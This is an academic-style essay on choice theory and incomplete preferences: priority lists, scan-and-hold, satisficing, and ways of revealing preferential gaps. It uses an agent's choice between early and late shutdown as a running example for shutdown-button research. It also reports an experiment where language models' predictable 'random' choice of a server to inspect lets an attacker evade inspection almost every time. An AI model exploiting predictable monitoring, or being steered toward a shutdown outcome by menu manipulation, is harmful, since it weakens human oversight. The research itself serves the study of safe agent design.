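Au and Kawai (2011), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice with Transitive Rationales*, study the priority-list rule itself. Their relation for the shortlist is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked, and their relation for the final pick is a linear order. One of their examples has the same picks as the earlier selector that satisfied γ despite a pairwise cycle. An agent that prefers y to z and uses the list z, x, y makes these picks. Au and Kawai note that one can read the relation for the final pick, without changing the choices, either as a tie-breaking rule or as the decision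 maker's real preference, with the shortlist resulting from some other criterion.

In *A Simple Model of Two-Stage Choice*, Horan (2016) examines shortlist methods that use two transitive relations, either of which may leave some pairs unranked. Horan notes that requiring the second relation to rank every pair does not further restrict behaviour, so priority lists can produce every pattern of single picks that two transitive relations can.

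Horan describes these rules by how an unchosen option can affect a pick. Suppose adding well-paid law to the menu makes the woman switch from ordinary law to music. With a priority list, this can happen only because well-paid law beats ordinary law, so ordinary law never affects her pick while well-paid law is available. Horan's main axiom, Strong Exclusivity, extends this restriction to every pair of options and to a less direct form of the same reversal. Together with γ, it characterizes the choices that two transitive relations can produce. Horan also shows that the picks from pairs, and from the triples whose pairwise picks form a cycle, determine the picks from all other menus.

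### Why checklists do not have this problem

A checklist also eliminates options in a fixed order, but its choices always match those of a complete ranking. *A million answers to twenty questions* (Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) describes a car buyer who looks for cars below a maximum price, then those with a manual transmission, then sports cars, then Italian cars. At each step the buyer drops the cars that lack the property, unless all the remaining cars lack it.

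The ranking behind a checklist comes from giving each option a 1 for each property it has and a 0 for each it lacks, in checklist order. Of two options, the one with a 1 at the first property where they differ ranks higher. Options with the same digits are tied. The buyer ends up with the highest-ranked options on every menu, because the checklist eliminates an option only when another option on the menu has a property it lacks and the two agree on every earlier property.

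The translating agent needs only two properties, first "shuts down at noon" and then "is s1 or l1". Then s1 has the digits 11, s2 has 10, l1 has 01 and l2 has 00, and the agent chooses as if it had the ranking s1, s2, l1, l2. Each additional property doubles the number of levels a checklist can distinguish, so 20 properties can separate more than a million levels. Mandler and colleagues use this to argue that maximizing utility need not require much computation.

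Priority lists and checklists are both lexicographic procedures, meaning that a later criterion matters only where earlier ones have not settled the choice. They behave differently because the criteria on a checklist are properties, and every option that has a property eliminates every option that lacks it. Suppose well-paid law has a property that ordinary law lacks. If music has the property too, it also eliminates ordinary law, and if music lacks it, well-paid law eliminates music. Under the woman's preferences, well-paid law eliminates ordinary law, but music neither eliminates ordinary law nor is eliminated by well-paid law.

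Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, allow for such neutral options. At each step of their procedure, good options eliminate bad ones, while neutral options eliminate nothing and are never eliminated. The woman's rule takes three steps. In the first, well-paid law is good, ordinary law is bad and music is neutral. In the second, ordinary law is good and the others are bad. In the third, music is good and well-paid law is bad. These steps reproduce all her picks, including the cycle. Once options can be neutral, a complete ranking is no longer guaranteed to fit the choices.

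Mandler and colleagues show that their result also holds if each step uses a ranking with many levels, as long as the ranking is complete and transitive. An agent can use shutdown time as one step and the number of documents as another, and its choices will still fit a complete ranking. It loses this guarantee if the ranking at any step is incomplete.

An agent might try to avoid the problem by merging its preferences and the list into a single relation before choosing. In this relation, one option ranks above another if the agent prefers it, or if the preferences don't rank the two and it comes earlier on the list. The agent then chooses an option that no other option ranks above. *Lexicographic compositions of multiple criteria for decision making* (Houy and Tadenuma, 2009) compares this approach with elimination in stages.

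If the list contains no failing triple, choosing by the merged relation gives the same picks as the priority-list rule. But with the list y, z, x, the merged relation puts x above y, y above z, and z above x, so the agent has nothing to take when all three are available. Eliminating in stages always leaves the agent with a pick, but that pick may depend on options the agent does not take.

### A hidden completion or a sensitive rule

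If the agent may face every pair and triple of options, the theorem for consistent selectors applies to any selector, whether or not it uses a priority list. Either the selector makes the same picks as some linear completion, even if its designer never wrote one down, or, for at least one menu, removing some unchosen options changes the pick.

A designer who gives the translating agent a consistent list therefore gets the behaviour of one of the six completions, although the agent's gaps remain. With one of the ten inconsistent lists, the choice between early and late shutdown can depend on trajectories that the agent does not take, so whoever decides which trajectories are available can influence that choice. For example, someone can get the agent with the list s2, l2, s1, l1 to keep running until six just by removing the best long trajectory.

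## Rules that depend on position or on what is found first

In the previous section, the agent applied its own priority list, the same one for every menu. In many choices, the order comes with the menu instead. A ballot lists candidates in some order, a shop's website shows its cameras from top to bottom, and job offers arrive one after another. A rule that uses this order can pick different options from the same menu when the order changes.

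Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, replace the menu of the standard theory with a list, meaning a sequence of different options. A rule in their model picks one option from every list, so it can treat "law, then music" differently from "music, then law". Simple rules of this kind are easy to confuse with one another:

- First undominated: the agent discards every dominated option and takes the earliest one that remains.
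- Scan and hold: the agent holds the first option and goes through the others in order. It swaps the held option for a new one only if it strictly prefers the new one, and it takes whatever it holds at the end.
- Satisficing: the agent takes the first option that is good enough by some standard and ignores the rest.

Suppose the woman choosing a career hears about ordinary law first, then music, then better-paid law. If she takes the first undominated offer, she becomes a musician, because better-paid law rules out ordinary law. If she scans and holds, she keeps ordinary law when music comes up, since she doesn't prefer music to it, and later swaps it for better-paid law. If she satisfices and ordinary law is good enough, she accepts it and never hears about better-paid law.

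As before, the agent prefers x to y and does not rank z against either. The table shows the picks for every order, assuming all three options are good enough for the satisficer.

| Order | First undominated | Scan and hold | Satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | x | x | x |
| x, z, y | x | x | x |
| y, x, z | x | x | y |
| y, z, x | z | x | y |
| z, x, y | z | z | z |
| z, y, x | z | z | z |

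### Why scan and hold never ends on a dominated option

The satisficer sometimes takes y even though x is on the menu. An agent using scan and hold never makes this mistake if its preferences are transitive.

Suppose the agent ends up with h, but the list contains an option w that it prefers to h. Every swap is an improvement, so by transitivity the agent prefers h to everything it held earlier. It therefore never held w, since it can't prefer both h to w and w to h. So it passed w over while holding some option g, which means that it doesn't prefer w to g. But g is either h or something the agent held before h, and in both cases the agent prefers w to g because it prefers w to h, which is a contradiction.

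The argument fails without transitivity. Suppose the agent prefers h to g and w to h, but does not prefer w to g. Given the list g, w, h, it passes over w, swaps g for h, and ends with h, although it prefers w to h.

Rubinstein and Salant call this procedure "successive choice", and Güney (2014), in *A theory of iterative choice in lists*, calls the held option the current survivor. In one of Rubinstein and Salant's versions, a person adds a bonus to the value of whatever she holds and swaps only for something worth more than the total. The relation that determines when she swaps is transitive even if the bonus varies between options, so the proof applies. She may miss the most valuable option, but the one she ends with falls short by no more than its own bonus.

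Scan and hold also takes little computation and memory. With 20 options, the agent makes 19 comparisons and remembers one option at a time. An agent looking for the first undominated option has to check each candidate against the others, so it can't choose even the first option on the list until it has seen all of them.

An agent that scans and holds ends with either the first option on the list or something it prefers to that option. The translating agent has gaps between all short and all long trajectories, so if it scans and holds, the length of the first trajectory on the list determines when it shuts down. Given s2, l1, s1, l2, it ends with s1 and shuts down at noon. An agent that took the first undominated trajectory would pick l1 from the same list and run until six.

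Shuffling the list doesn't remove this difference. Suppose the menu holds nine short trajectories and one long one, and the agent strictly ranks the short ones. If it takes the first undominated trajectory, it chooses each length equally often. With scan and hold, it shuts down at noon nine times out of ten, because a short trajectory comes first that often. Someone who wanted an early shutdown could make it more likely by adding short trajectories that the agent would never end up with.

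### Good enough

Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s because he thought people lack the information and computing power to find the best option. As Tyson quotes him, a satisficer picks something that meets specified criteria but need not be "in any sense the best".

Unlike the other two rules, satisficing lets an agent stop early, but the agent may then take a dominated option. Satisficing is therefore not a selector, even if the order never changes. It can still be consistent. In Rubinstein and Salant's version, an agent that finds nothing good enough takes the last option on the list. With one fixed order, this agent chooses as if it ranked the acceptable options in list order, followed by the unacceptable ones in reverse. Its picks satisfy contraction consistency, but the ranking need not respect its preferences. If s2 comes before s1 and both are good enough, it always picks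 s2 over s1.

The theorem for consistent selectors requires the agent to avoid the worse option in every pair. This agent fails that requirement but meets all the others, so consistency tests alone can't show that an agent acts on its preferences.

The standard may also vary with the menu. Tyson gives an example with four options worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. On the full menu the threshold is 1, so the person accepts any of the top three. Without the option worth 0, the threshold rises to 3 and she accepts only the best. She therefore accepts the option worth 1 from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, which violates contraction consistency. Tyson reads this as a limit on perception, with people noticing more of their own preferences when they have fewer options to think about.

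### What order can settle without inconsistency

Rubinstein and Salant study two conditions on rules for choosing from lists and prove that they are equivalent. Under partition independence, one can cut the list in two, choose from each part, and then choose between the two winners in their original order, without affecting the result. Under the other condition, which is contraction consistency for lists, deleting an unchosen option doesn't change the pick.

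They also prove that a rule satisfies them if and only if it maximizes a complete ranking, possibly with ties, and, for each group of tied options, either always takes the first or always takes the last. An employer who grades all applicants and hires the earliest among those with the highest grade follows such a rule. In the solution to an exam he set at Princeton, Rubinstein (2002) proves the special case in which the pick does not depend on the order. The ranking then has no ties, as in the theorem for consistent selectors.

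Gaps don't fit into this result the way ties do. Suppose an agent always picks x over y, has no preference between z and either of them, and picks whichever of y and z comes first. Take the list y, z, x. If we cut it before x, the agent picks y from the first part and then x over y, so it picks x from the whole list. Deleting y must not change this, so the agent also picks x from the list z, x. Now take the list x, y, z and cut it after x. The agent again picks y from its part and then x over y, so after we delete y, it picks x from the list x, z. It therefore picks x over z in both orders. The position of the options can settle the gap between y and z or the gap between x and z, but not both.

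The first-undominated and scan-and-hold rules both use position to settle every gap, so they both violate the conditions. Under first-undominated, removing an option the agent didn't pick can change its pick only if the removed option was undominated, as the previous section showed for priority lists. Under scan-and-hold, this can happen only if the removed option was dominated. The agent keeps the first undominated option it holds, so any other option it held was dominated, and removing an option it never held makes no difference.

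Scanning and holding can give strange results, because an option the woman later gives up can affect her final choice. If she considers ordinary law, music and better-paid law, in that order, she ends with better-paid law. If the firm had never made the ordinary offer, she would have held music from the start and become a musician.

Rubinstein and Salant prove that their conditions hold if and only if adding an option never raises the chance that the agent picks an existing one, whatever the probabilities of the different list orders. Scan and hold fails this test when all orders are equally likely. From x and z, the agent picks x half the time. After we add y, it picks x in four of the six orders, so the chance rises to two thirds.

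Rubinstein and Salant also describe dividing the choice into a knockout tournament. If each match goes to the preferred option, or to the earlier one when there is a gap, the tournament can end on a dominated option. Suppose the woman has a gap between teaching and every other career, and the list is ordinary law, teaching, music, better-paid law. Every match is then decided by position. Ordinary law beats teaching, music beats better-paid law, and ordinary law beats music, so she ends up with ordinary law although better-paid law dominates it. Scan and hold avoids this because a later option replaces the held one only if it is preferred.

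### Recovering the ranking by changing the order

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, generalize from lists to frames. A frame is anything observable that affects a choice but has no bearing on a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of presentation, a default, a deadline, or the number of options a person has time to consider. They warn against applying the model where the extra information matters to that assessment. For example, a matchmaker who pairs the same man with different women produces different outcomes, so the woman isn't a frame.

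The two rules that never pick a dominated option can each pick any undominated one, depending on the order of the list. If an undominated option comes first, both rules pick it, because no other option can rule it out or replace it.

An observer can therefore recover the agent's strict preferences by presenting each pair of options in both orders. If the agent picks the same option both times, it prefers that option. If its pick changes, it has no preference between the two. With 20 options, this takes 380 questions.

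The observer can also run the small-improvement test by reordering the options. If the woman's pick between music and law changes with the order, and still changes with it after the lawyer's raise, she has a preferential gap between the two careers.

Salant and Rubinstein prove a more general version for what they call salient consideration functions, where each frame brings its own complete ranking to mind and the person picks the top option. The options picked in at least one frame are then the undominated options of some transitive strict preference relation, provided one more condition holds: if an option is picked from each of two menus, in whatever frames, it is also picked in some frame from the two combined. To show that the match can fail without this condition, they imagine a person who ranks x above y above z and takes the best option in a good mood but the worst in a bad one.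 The person may pick either option from any pair, so pairwise choices reveal no strict preferences, yet the person never takes y when all three are available.

A relation that fits a person's choices may not be their preference. If a person takes the best of the first few options on a fixed list, and the number they consider varies, the fitting relation ranks one option above another when it is both better and earlier on the list. The choices don't show which of these two orders is the person's preference and which is only an order of attention. A satisficer's preferences are even harder to infer. A satisficer takes whichever of two acceptable options comes first, so the reordering test shows no preference between s1 and s2. But as Salant and Rubinstein point out, the satisficer may well care which it gets, and a planner who controlled the order would want to put the better options first.

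### When nobody sees the order

If the order never changes, both rules become ordinary selectors. First undominated becomes the priority-list rule. Scan and hold becomes a different selector, but under either rule, an agent choosing from a pair takes the preferred option, or the earlier one if neither is preferred.

The two selectors are consistent on exactly the same lists. If a list contains a failing triple, such as y, z, x, the picks from pairs form a cycle under either rule, so both are inconsistent. From that triple, scan and hold picks x, while the priority-list rule picks z. Without a failing triple, the picks from pairs follow a complete ranking. Each step of the scan is then a comparison under this ranking, so the agent ends with the menu's top option, as the priority-list agent does. With four trajectories, 14 of the 24 lists are consistent, and on those lists the two rules agree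 on every menu.

Yildiz (2016), in *List-rationalizable choice*, asks what an observer can learn when only the decision maker knows the list. A list-rational person goes through the options in a fixed private order, comparing the current winner with the next option and keeping whichever wins. The comparisons may follow any pattern, including a cycle. Yildiz cites Salant's argument that this is the only choice procedure that needs only one memory cell.

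The observer can sometimes infer that one option must come after another in a person's private list. Suppose the person picks x over y, y over z and z over x, and picks x from all three. Then z can't come after x, because z would beat it. And y must come before x, because only y could have eliminated z. So x comes last, but the order of y and z can't be inferred. Yildiz proves that some private list explains all the picks if and only if these inferences never form a cycle.

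An agent that prefers x to y and scans the list y, z, x makes these same picks. So does the previous section's priority-list agent that prefers y to z and uses the list z, x, y. The two agents have different preferences and rules, but they make the same choice from every menu drawn from these three options. With larger menus their choices can differ, and Yildiz notes that each procedure can produce choice patterns that the other cannot.

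### The option already held

The first option on a list matters so much under scan and hold because it serves as the status quo. A person who already has something, such as a job or an insurance plan, can apply the rule directly by keeping what she has unless she strictly prefers something else. The economist Truman Bewley assumed this behavior, which he called inertia, in his theory of decisions under uncertainty, where preferences may be incomplete.

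Masatlioglu and Ok's *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005) builds a theory of choice that allows for this bias and includes the standard theory as a special case. In their *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013), the starting option imposes psychological constraints, and the person maximizes utility within them. Salant and Rubinstein treat the status quo as a frame, which lets them specify exactly how it interacts with gaps in preferences.

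An agent that already holds an option d keeps it if it prefers no option on the menu to d. Otherwise it moves to one of the options it prefers to d, using a fixed completion of its preferences to decide which. While d remains the status quo, the agent's choices match a complete ranking that lists everything it prefers to d, then d, then everything else. The earlier argument that a consistent selector can pick any undominated option used the same ranking, as does Salant and Rubinstein's proof of their theorem about frames.

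However, the ranking that fits the agent's choices depends on the status quo, and no single ranking fits them all. If an agent prefers x to y but does not rank z against either, it will move from y to x but never from y to z, and it will keep z if it already holds it. To someone who observed the agent only while it held z, it would seem to rank z above everything else. Similarly, an agent that always leaves its shutdown button as it finds it could seem strongly attached to whatever setting it started with.

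A status quo rule would become a selector if "keep z" and "switch to z" counted as different options. But, as with the last apple in the basket, consistency would rule out little if options were described this finely.

### Position effects in people

Many experiments find that position affects people's choices. Rubinstein and Salant describe one by Wendy Liu and Itamar Simonson in which people saw ten products one at a time and decided at each step whether to keep their current choice or replace it. Among those who bought something, about 14 percent bought the first product and 18 percent the second, compared with the 10 percent expected for each if position made no difference. Early products could have an advantage because people tend to keep what they have already chosen or because they pay closer attention to those products, and the purchase figures can't distinguish these explanations.

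Rubinstein and Salant also asked 131 students at Tel Aviv University to imagine editing a law journal with one free slot, seven recommended papers in arbitrary order, and time to read only three. Of these students, 79 percent would read the first paper and 14 percent the fifth. An editor who publishes the best paper she reads may still publish one that is dominated by a paper she skipped. Adding two papers to the end of the list would put the fifth in the middle, where readers tend to look, so its chance of publication may rise despite the added competition.

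### Position effects in language models

Language models may not break ties at random, even though they produce text by sampling one token (a small piece of text) at a time from a probability distribution. They are poor at picking at random when asked to. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, prompted models from the Qwen3 and Gemini families to draw a value from a given set with equal probability in each of 1,024 independent calls. For the digits 0 to 9, all four models failed a test of uniformity, with p-values (the chance of so large a mismatch under true uniformity) below 10⁻²³⁴.

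Some of the bias is toward particular values. The models favoured numbers such as 7 and 42, and Qwen3, with its reasoning mode off, answered 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100. Some of the bias is toward particular positions. Asked to pick from "left, right, up, down, fire", a model tended to say "up", but when Gu and colleagues reordered the list to "up, down, left, right, fire", it tended to say "left" or "right". The third word was a favourite in both lists. Gemini models that wrote multiple-choice questions also tended to put the correct answer under C.

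Biases like these matter when someone can exploit them. In another test, Gemini models had to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. If the choice is uniform, an attacker who always strikes the same server succeeds 75 percent of the time. An attacker who struck the server the models inspected least would have succeeded between 96.6 and 99.9 percent of the time.

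Changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, didn't fix the problem. Later stages of training may make it worse. Gu and colleagues found that the finished reasoning version of OLMo 3, an open model, assigned a probability of 69 percent to the digit 3, compared with 13 percent for the version before those stages.

The models did much better when the randomness came from outside the model. When the prompt included a random number between 0 and 1, Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters turned it into draws that passed the tests for both uniform and bell-curve distributions. A tool for running code helped only if it used a different random seed on each call, because otherwise the program returned the same result every time.

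These experiments make it unsafe to assume that a model without a preference will choose at random. Its pick may depend in a fairly stable way on the wording and order of the prompt, much like the pick of a selector that follows an unwritten list. The experiments don't measure preferences, because the models were told to choose at random and had no stake in the result. They also don't show that models can't learn to randomize. Gu and colleagues cite work in which networks of the same type learned randomness through special training, and Cullen and colleagues aim to train it with their reward.

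Measuring a model's preferences through pairwise choices therefore requires asking about each pair in both orders. Otherwise, a habit of answering A looks like a preference for whichever option is listed as A. When both orders are used, the same habit makes each option win half the time. That result looks like indifference, but it could also come from a model with a preferential gap between the options, or from a satisficer that prefers one but accepts either. The small-improvement test can reveal a gap. To check for satisficing, the evaluator can use pairs in which one option is clearly better, such as nine translated documents against eight with the same shutdown time. If the answer still depends on position, order is overriding a preference the model was expected to have, and asking in both orders can't be relied on to recover its ranking.

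## What can be inferred about preferences from fixed choices

Suppose the woman choosing a career always takes music when it is available, and otherwise takes better-paid law over ordinary law. Someone watching her choices would conclude that she ranks music first, better-paid law second and ordinary law third. She might answer that she never managed to compare music with law, and made music her rule only to stop worrying about it. Her selector is consistent, so by the theorem for consistent selectors, her choice from any menu of these careers will fit the observer's ranking.

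The observer is relying on a behaviourist argument:

1. On every menu, the agent picks the option that a certain linear order ranks highest.
2. An agent prefers x to y if and only if it would pick x from a menu of just x and y.
3. A linear order ranks one option in every pair above the other, so the agent prefers one option in every pair. Its preferences are therefore complete.

The reasoning is valid, and every consistent selector satisfies the first premise. Half of the second premise also holds, since a selector never picks the worse option of a pair. The other half, that an agent prefers whatever it would pick, is disputed. A behaviourist defends it by asking what else a preference could be. If the woman's gap never affects any choice, it seems to explain nothing that the ranking doesn't.

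### Picking an option and finding it acceptable

The usual reply is that a pick shows only that the option was acceptable. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021) write in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* that, without assuming completeness, we can infer only that the agent didn't strictly prefer any unchosen option to the chosen one. The woman's picks rule out a preference for law over music, but she may prefer music, be indifferent, or have no ranking of the two.

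Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, distinguishes an agent's behavioural preferences, which describe what it would select, from its cognitive preferences, which describe what it likes. The two are compatible if the agent selects the option it likes strictly better whenever there is one. When it likes neither option better, it may select either.

In Danan's main example, an agent chooses between bundles of two goods, say apples and pears. It takes the bundle with more fruit in total or, if the totals are equal, the one with more apples. Its preferences may match this behaviour exactly, or it may care only about the total and use apples to break ties. It may even not care about fruit at all and follow the whole procedure out of habit. All three explanations are consistent with every choice the agent will make.

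The difference between choosing an option and preferring it matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's preferences. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, imagines a community deciding between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees. Basel and Cora are indifferent, but each has to name one project, and both name the playground. The playground wins the vote, although the trees would have been better for Anna and no worse for the others.

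A behaviourist can still ask what makes it true that the woman found law acceptable if she never takes it. The answer has to come from something other than her actual picks, such as how she arrives at them or what she would do if her rule were different. Suppose the translating agent stores its preferences in one table and its tie-break order in another. If a designer rewrites the tie-break order, the agent may pick a long trajectory where it used to pick a short one, even though its table of preferences is unchanged. An agent that strictly preferred the short trajectory would not switch. So the disagreement narrows to which facts count as behaviour. A behaviourist who counts only the agent's picks under its present rule can't tell a tie-break from a strict preference, while one who also counts what it would pick under other rules can.

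### Offering the same menu again

Petersen defends preferential gaps with an argument about repeated choices. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. For example, A could be a career in law, A+ the same career with better pay, and B a career in music. Offered all three, the agent will pick A+ or B. Petersen argues that if it picks B, we can't conclude that it strictly prefers B to A+, because it might pick A+ the next time it gets the same options, and a strict preference would rule that out.

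Indifference between B and A+ doesn't fit either. Since the agent prefers A+ to A, it would then also prefer B to A, and so would never choose A from a menu of A and B, whereas an agent with a preferential gap between B and A+ might.

The argument depends on the claim that the agent might take A+. The agent's preferences permit this, but whether it ever happens depends on how the agent selects among acceptable options. An agent that flips a coin will eventually take both options, which gives the observer Petersen's evidence. An agent with a selector will make the same choice every time, so the observer will never get that evidence.

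Petersen also argues that treating gaps as indifference leads to wrong predictions when a new option appears. Suppose we treat the agent as indifferent between A+ and B. On the original menu, we correctly predict that it will take one of them. Now replace A with B+, an improved version of B. Since the agent prefers B+ to B and is supposedly indifferent between B and A+, we have to predict that it will take B+. But it has a gap between A+ and B+, so it might well take A+. The table compares this reading with the others.

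| What we assume about the agent | Prediction for A, A+, B | Prediction for A+, B, B+ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between the A options and the B options | A+ or B | A+ or B+ |
| Indifference between A+ and B | A+ or B | B+ |
| Strict ranking B+, B, A+, A | B | B+ |
| Strict ranking B+, A+, B, A | A+ | B+ |
| Strict ranking A+, B+, B, A | A+ | A+ |

If an agent takes B from one menu and A+ from the other, only the assumption of gaps fits its choices. An inconsistent selector can therefore reveal its inconsistency even if it faces each menu just once. A consistent selector can't make this pair of choices, because it would have to rank B above A+, A+ above B+, and B+ above B. Its choices will always match one of the strict rankings. For example, taking A+ from both menus rules out indifference but not the ranking in the last row.

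Petersen cares about preferences because they help us predict what an agent will do, since one can always rationalize a choice afterwards. By that standard, the gaps are more useful to an observer who knows the agent's preferences but not its selector. Once the observer has seen the consistent selector's choices, a strict ranking predicts every pick exactly, while the gaps predict only "A+ or B". If somebody changes the selector, the ranking stops working and the gaps become more useful again.

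One critic of Petersen's essay objected that a machine's actual choices are what matter for a shutdown button, because operators need it to behave well, and options that its preferences merely permit don't help them. That objection is about how useful gaps are, so it can be right even if the behaviourist is wrong about what preferences are.

### Why improving an option doesn't settle the matter

The small-improvement test starts from two options between which the agent has no preference, and a fixed pick can't show that it has none.

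Suppose the agent picks B over A, and still picks B after we replace A with A+. We'd expect this from an agent with a gap whose tie-break order puts B first, but also from one that strictly prefers B to A+ and A+ to A. Larger improvements to A may not help us tell the two apart. If the woman turns down every raise the law firm offers, she may value music above any salary, or she may have a rule that puts music first. We might find the rule more believable for a person, but for a machine it's hard to say which is more likely without knowing how somebody built it.

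The agent may also switch to A as soon as we improve A. Savage thought such a switch could reveal indifference. If the agent picks B over A, but adding any bonus to A, however small, makes it pick A, then its original pick was arbitrary. Danan turns this into a theorem by assuming that the agent's tastes are complete, that strict preferences don't vanish under tiny changes to the options, and that every option has slightly better ones arbitrarily close to it. Under these assumptions, the agent likes a at least as much as b if and only if it picks a, or options as close to a as we like, over b. In the fruit example, the theorem lets us identify the agent that cares only about the total.

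This inference assumes complete preferences, however, and fails without that assumption. Suppose the woman has a preference gap between law and music at every salary, but always takes the better-paid job, and takes music when the pay is equal. Her choices are consistent, and they respect her preferences, since within each career she prefers more money. A raise of one dollar is enough to make her switch, so we would wrongly infer from Danan's method that she is indifferent between law and music at equal pay. The method fails here because her rule for filling the gap leads to the same choices as indifference would.

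One pattern of choices does establish a gap in an agent's preferences. Suppose we know that the agent prefers A+ to A, but it picks A over B and B over A+. A complete ranking that fit these choices would have A at least as good as B and B at least as good as A+, and therefore A at least as good as A+. That contradicts the known preference, so no complete ranking fits, even one with ties. But a consistent selector never chooses this way, because if it picks A over B, it ranks A+ above both.

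Beresteanu and Rigotti find a similar effect in whole populations. If everyone's preferences are complete, making an option more attractive can't reduce the share of people who choose it. If preferences are incomplete, it can, because some people still can't compare the improved option with the alternatives and may happen to choose differently than before.

### Sen's completed extension

The completed extension, as Sen calls it, is another way to turn incomplete preferences into a complete relation. It counts x as at least as good as y whenever the agent doesn't strictly prefer y to x, so every gap in the preferences becomes indifference.

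Despite the similar name, this is usually not a completion in the sense used so far, because it isn't transitive. It ranks music equal to both ordinary and better-paid law, even though the woman prefers one law career to the other.

A single gap makes the completed extension intransitive. If there is a gap between x and y, then by Mandler's definition some third option z compares differently with each of them. If x beats z and y does not, then z can't beat y, because x would then beat y. So y and z are unranked, and the completed extension ranks z level with y and y level with x, although x beats z. The argument is the same if y beats z and x does not, or if z beats only one of them. When there are no gaps, every unranked pair is a case of indifference, and the completed extension is transitive.

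Sen's relation is useful because it reproduces the agent's acceptable options exactly. An option is undominated if and only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu under the completed extension. Completeness without transitivity therefore doesn't change which options are acceptable, and we can describe an agent with preference gaps as having complete preferences if we allow indifference to be intransitive.

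We can't learn anything about the selector from the completed extension, because all 512 selectors for the four trajectories always pick an option that is best under it, including the ones whose picks form a cycle. Only six selectors match a linear completion. A linear completion is transitive and predicts each pick exactly, but only by adding a strict preference wherever the agent had a gap. For the woman who always takes music, Sen's relation adds an indifference between music and each law career, while the linear completion adds a preference for music that comes from her rule.

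### Tests that could still find the gap

If picks from fixed menus can't reveal the gap, an observer has to change something else.

Reordering the options exposes a rule that depends on the order in which they are presented, but a rule that follows a private list gives the same pick in every order. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence of a preference than it looks.

**Offers to switch.** Paying to switch doesn't prove a preference. Someone who prefers music to law should be willing to give up a little salary to move from law to music, but an agent whose list puts every musical career before every legal one will also take the lower-paid music job. Refusing to switch can prove a gap in preferences. Suppose the woman has law and turns down better-paid music, and on another occasion has music and turns down better-paid law. A complete ranking would have to put law at least level with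 better-paid music, and music at least level with better-paid law. Since she prefers more pay within each career, those comparisons form a cycle. An agent that keeps what it has unless it prefers something else will show this pattern, but a consistent selector won't, because it ignores what the agent has.

A consistent selector that covers every possible option already ranks any new option the agent meets. But a selector that a designer wrote by hand as a list may leave some options out. The agent must then choose some other way, and its new choices could form a cycle with its earlier ones, which would show that no single ranking fits them all.

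If an agent's preferences and tie-break order are stored separately, the designer can reverse the tie-break order and offer every pair again. The agent's choice will change only for pairs its preferences leave unranked, so the designer can recover its strict preferences exactly. A trained neural network may have no separate tie-break order to reverse. And as Au and Kawai noted about shortlists, finding two relations in a mechanism doesn't settle which one should count as the preference. The designer would also need to know what else the agent uses each relation for.

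An observer can ask for all the acceptable options instead of just one. Gerasimou did this with 141 participants in a laboratory at St Andrews, using six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20 in total. Participants saw 50 menus of two, three or four pairs and could tick as many pairs as they liked. A computer then drew one menu for each person. Those who had ticked only some of its pairs could take any one of these and keep their full cash payment, or give up part of the cash to take a different pair. Those who had ticked every pair got one at random, which was risky if they preferred one pair to another but harmless if they were indifferent.

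Gerasimou excluded three participants who ticked everything on every menu. Of the remaining 138, 100 came close to maximizing a complete ranking, meaning that their answers fit one after dropping at most 15 of the 50. For 83 of these 100, the best-fitting rankings contained at least one tie. An experiment that allowed only single picks would have recorded strict preferences instead. However, Gerasimou fitted only complete rankings, and no pair of gift cards was an improved version of another. A participant who could not rank two pairs, even as equally good, could therefore have ticked both and looked indifferent.

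An agent that strictly prefers music to law has no reason to let a coin decide between them. So if an agent that always picks music when it chooses for itself is willing to let a coin decide, it probably doesn't have that preference. A refusal is harder to interpret, because letting the coin decide is itself an option, and the agent's fixed rule may simply place it below music.

**Putting off the choice.** In *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, Danan (2005) observes that people who must choose now will choose something, and that someone with complete preferences could have chosen the same. He proposes counting a person as undecided between two options if they would strictly rather postpone the choice than commit to either. Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer tested this by letting subjects choose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains, either immediately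 or in a later session. They added a small bonus for committing early, to make sure that those who waited really wanted to. They found significant violations of completeness.

A related experiment shows that consistent choices are weak evidence of complete preferences. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) fits a model in which people choose when a menu has a most preferred option and defer otherwise. Someone who behaves this way has incomplete preferences, yet all their active choices are consistent. The model did better than ordinary utility maximization for most of the subjects who showed this pattern of deferral.

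Postponing a choice works as a test for preference gaps because people hope to know their preferences better later. An artificial agent whose gaps are permanent has nothing to gain by waiting, so it may choose immediately despite those gaps.

### What choice data can and cannot establish

The case that choices can reveal gaps in preferences rests largely on Eliaz and Ok (2006). *Indifference or indecisiveness?* weakens Samuelson's weak axiom to allow for incomplete preferences, using sets of acceptable options as data. Suppose the woman accepts every undominated career. She accepts both ordinary law and music when they are the only options, but stops accepting ordinary law when better-paid law is added. This violates the weak axiom, which requires her to keep accepting ordinary law if she still accepts music. The weaker axiom requires this only if, for each option she accepts on the larger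 menu, she has accepted ordinary law when that option was available. She has never accepted ordinary law when better-paid law was available, so her answers satisfy the weaker axiom.

Eliaz and Ok, much like Mandler, treat a person as indifferent between two unranked options if both compare in the same way with every other option. Whether someone counts as indifferent can therefore depend on which other options are available for comparison. If law and music were the only careers in the data, the woman would count as indifferent between them because there would be no third career to compare them with. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) points out that if we look only at which options people accept, requiring preferences to follow this convention puts no extra restriction on their choices. We can learn from the data which pairs are unranked, but the convention partly determines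 which of them count as gaps and which as ties.

*Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid 2022) applies the same idea to choices that vary, treating an option as acceptable if the agent sometimes picks it. Suppose someone picks music over law half the time and music over better-paid law half the time, but always picks better-paid law over ordinary law. If their preferences are transitive, they can't be indifferent in both of the first two cases. If an agent picks every undominated option with positive probability and never picks a dominated one, its choices from pairs uniquely determine its preferences.

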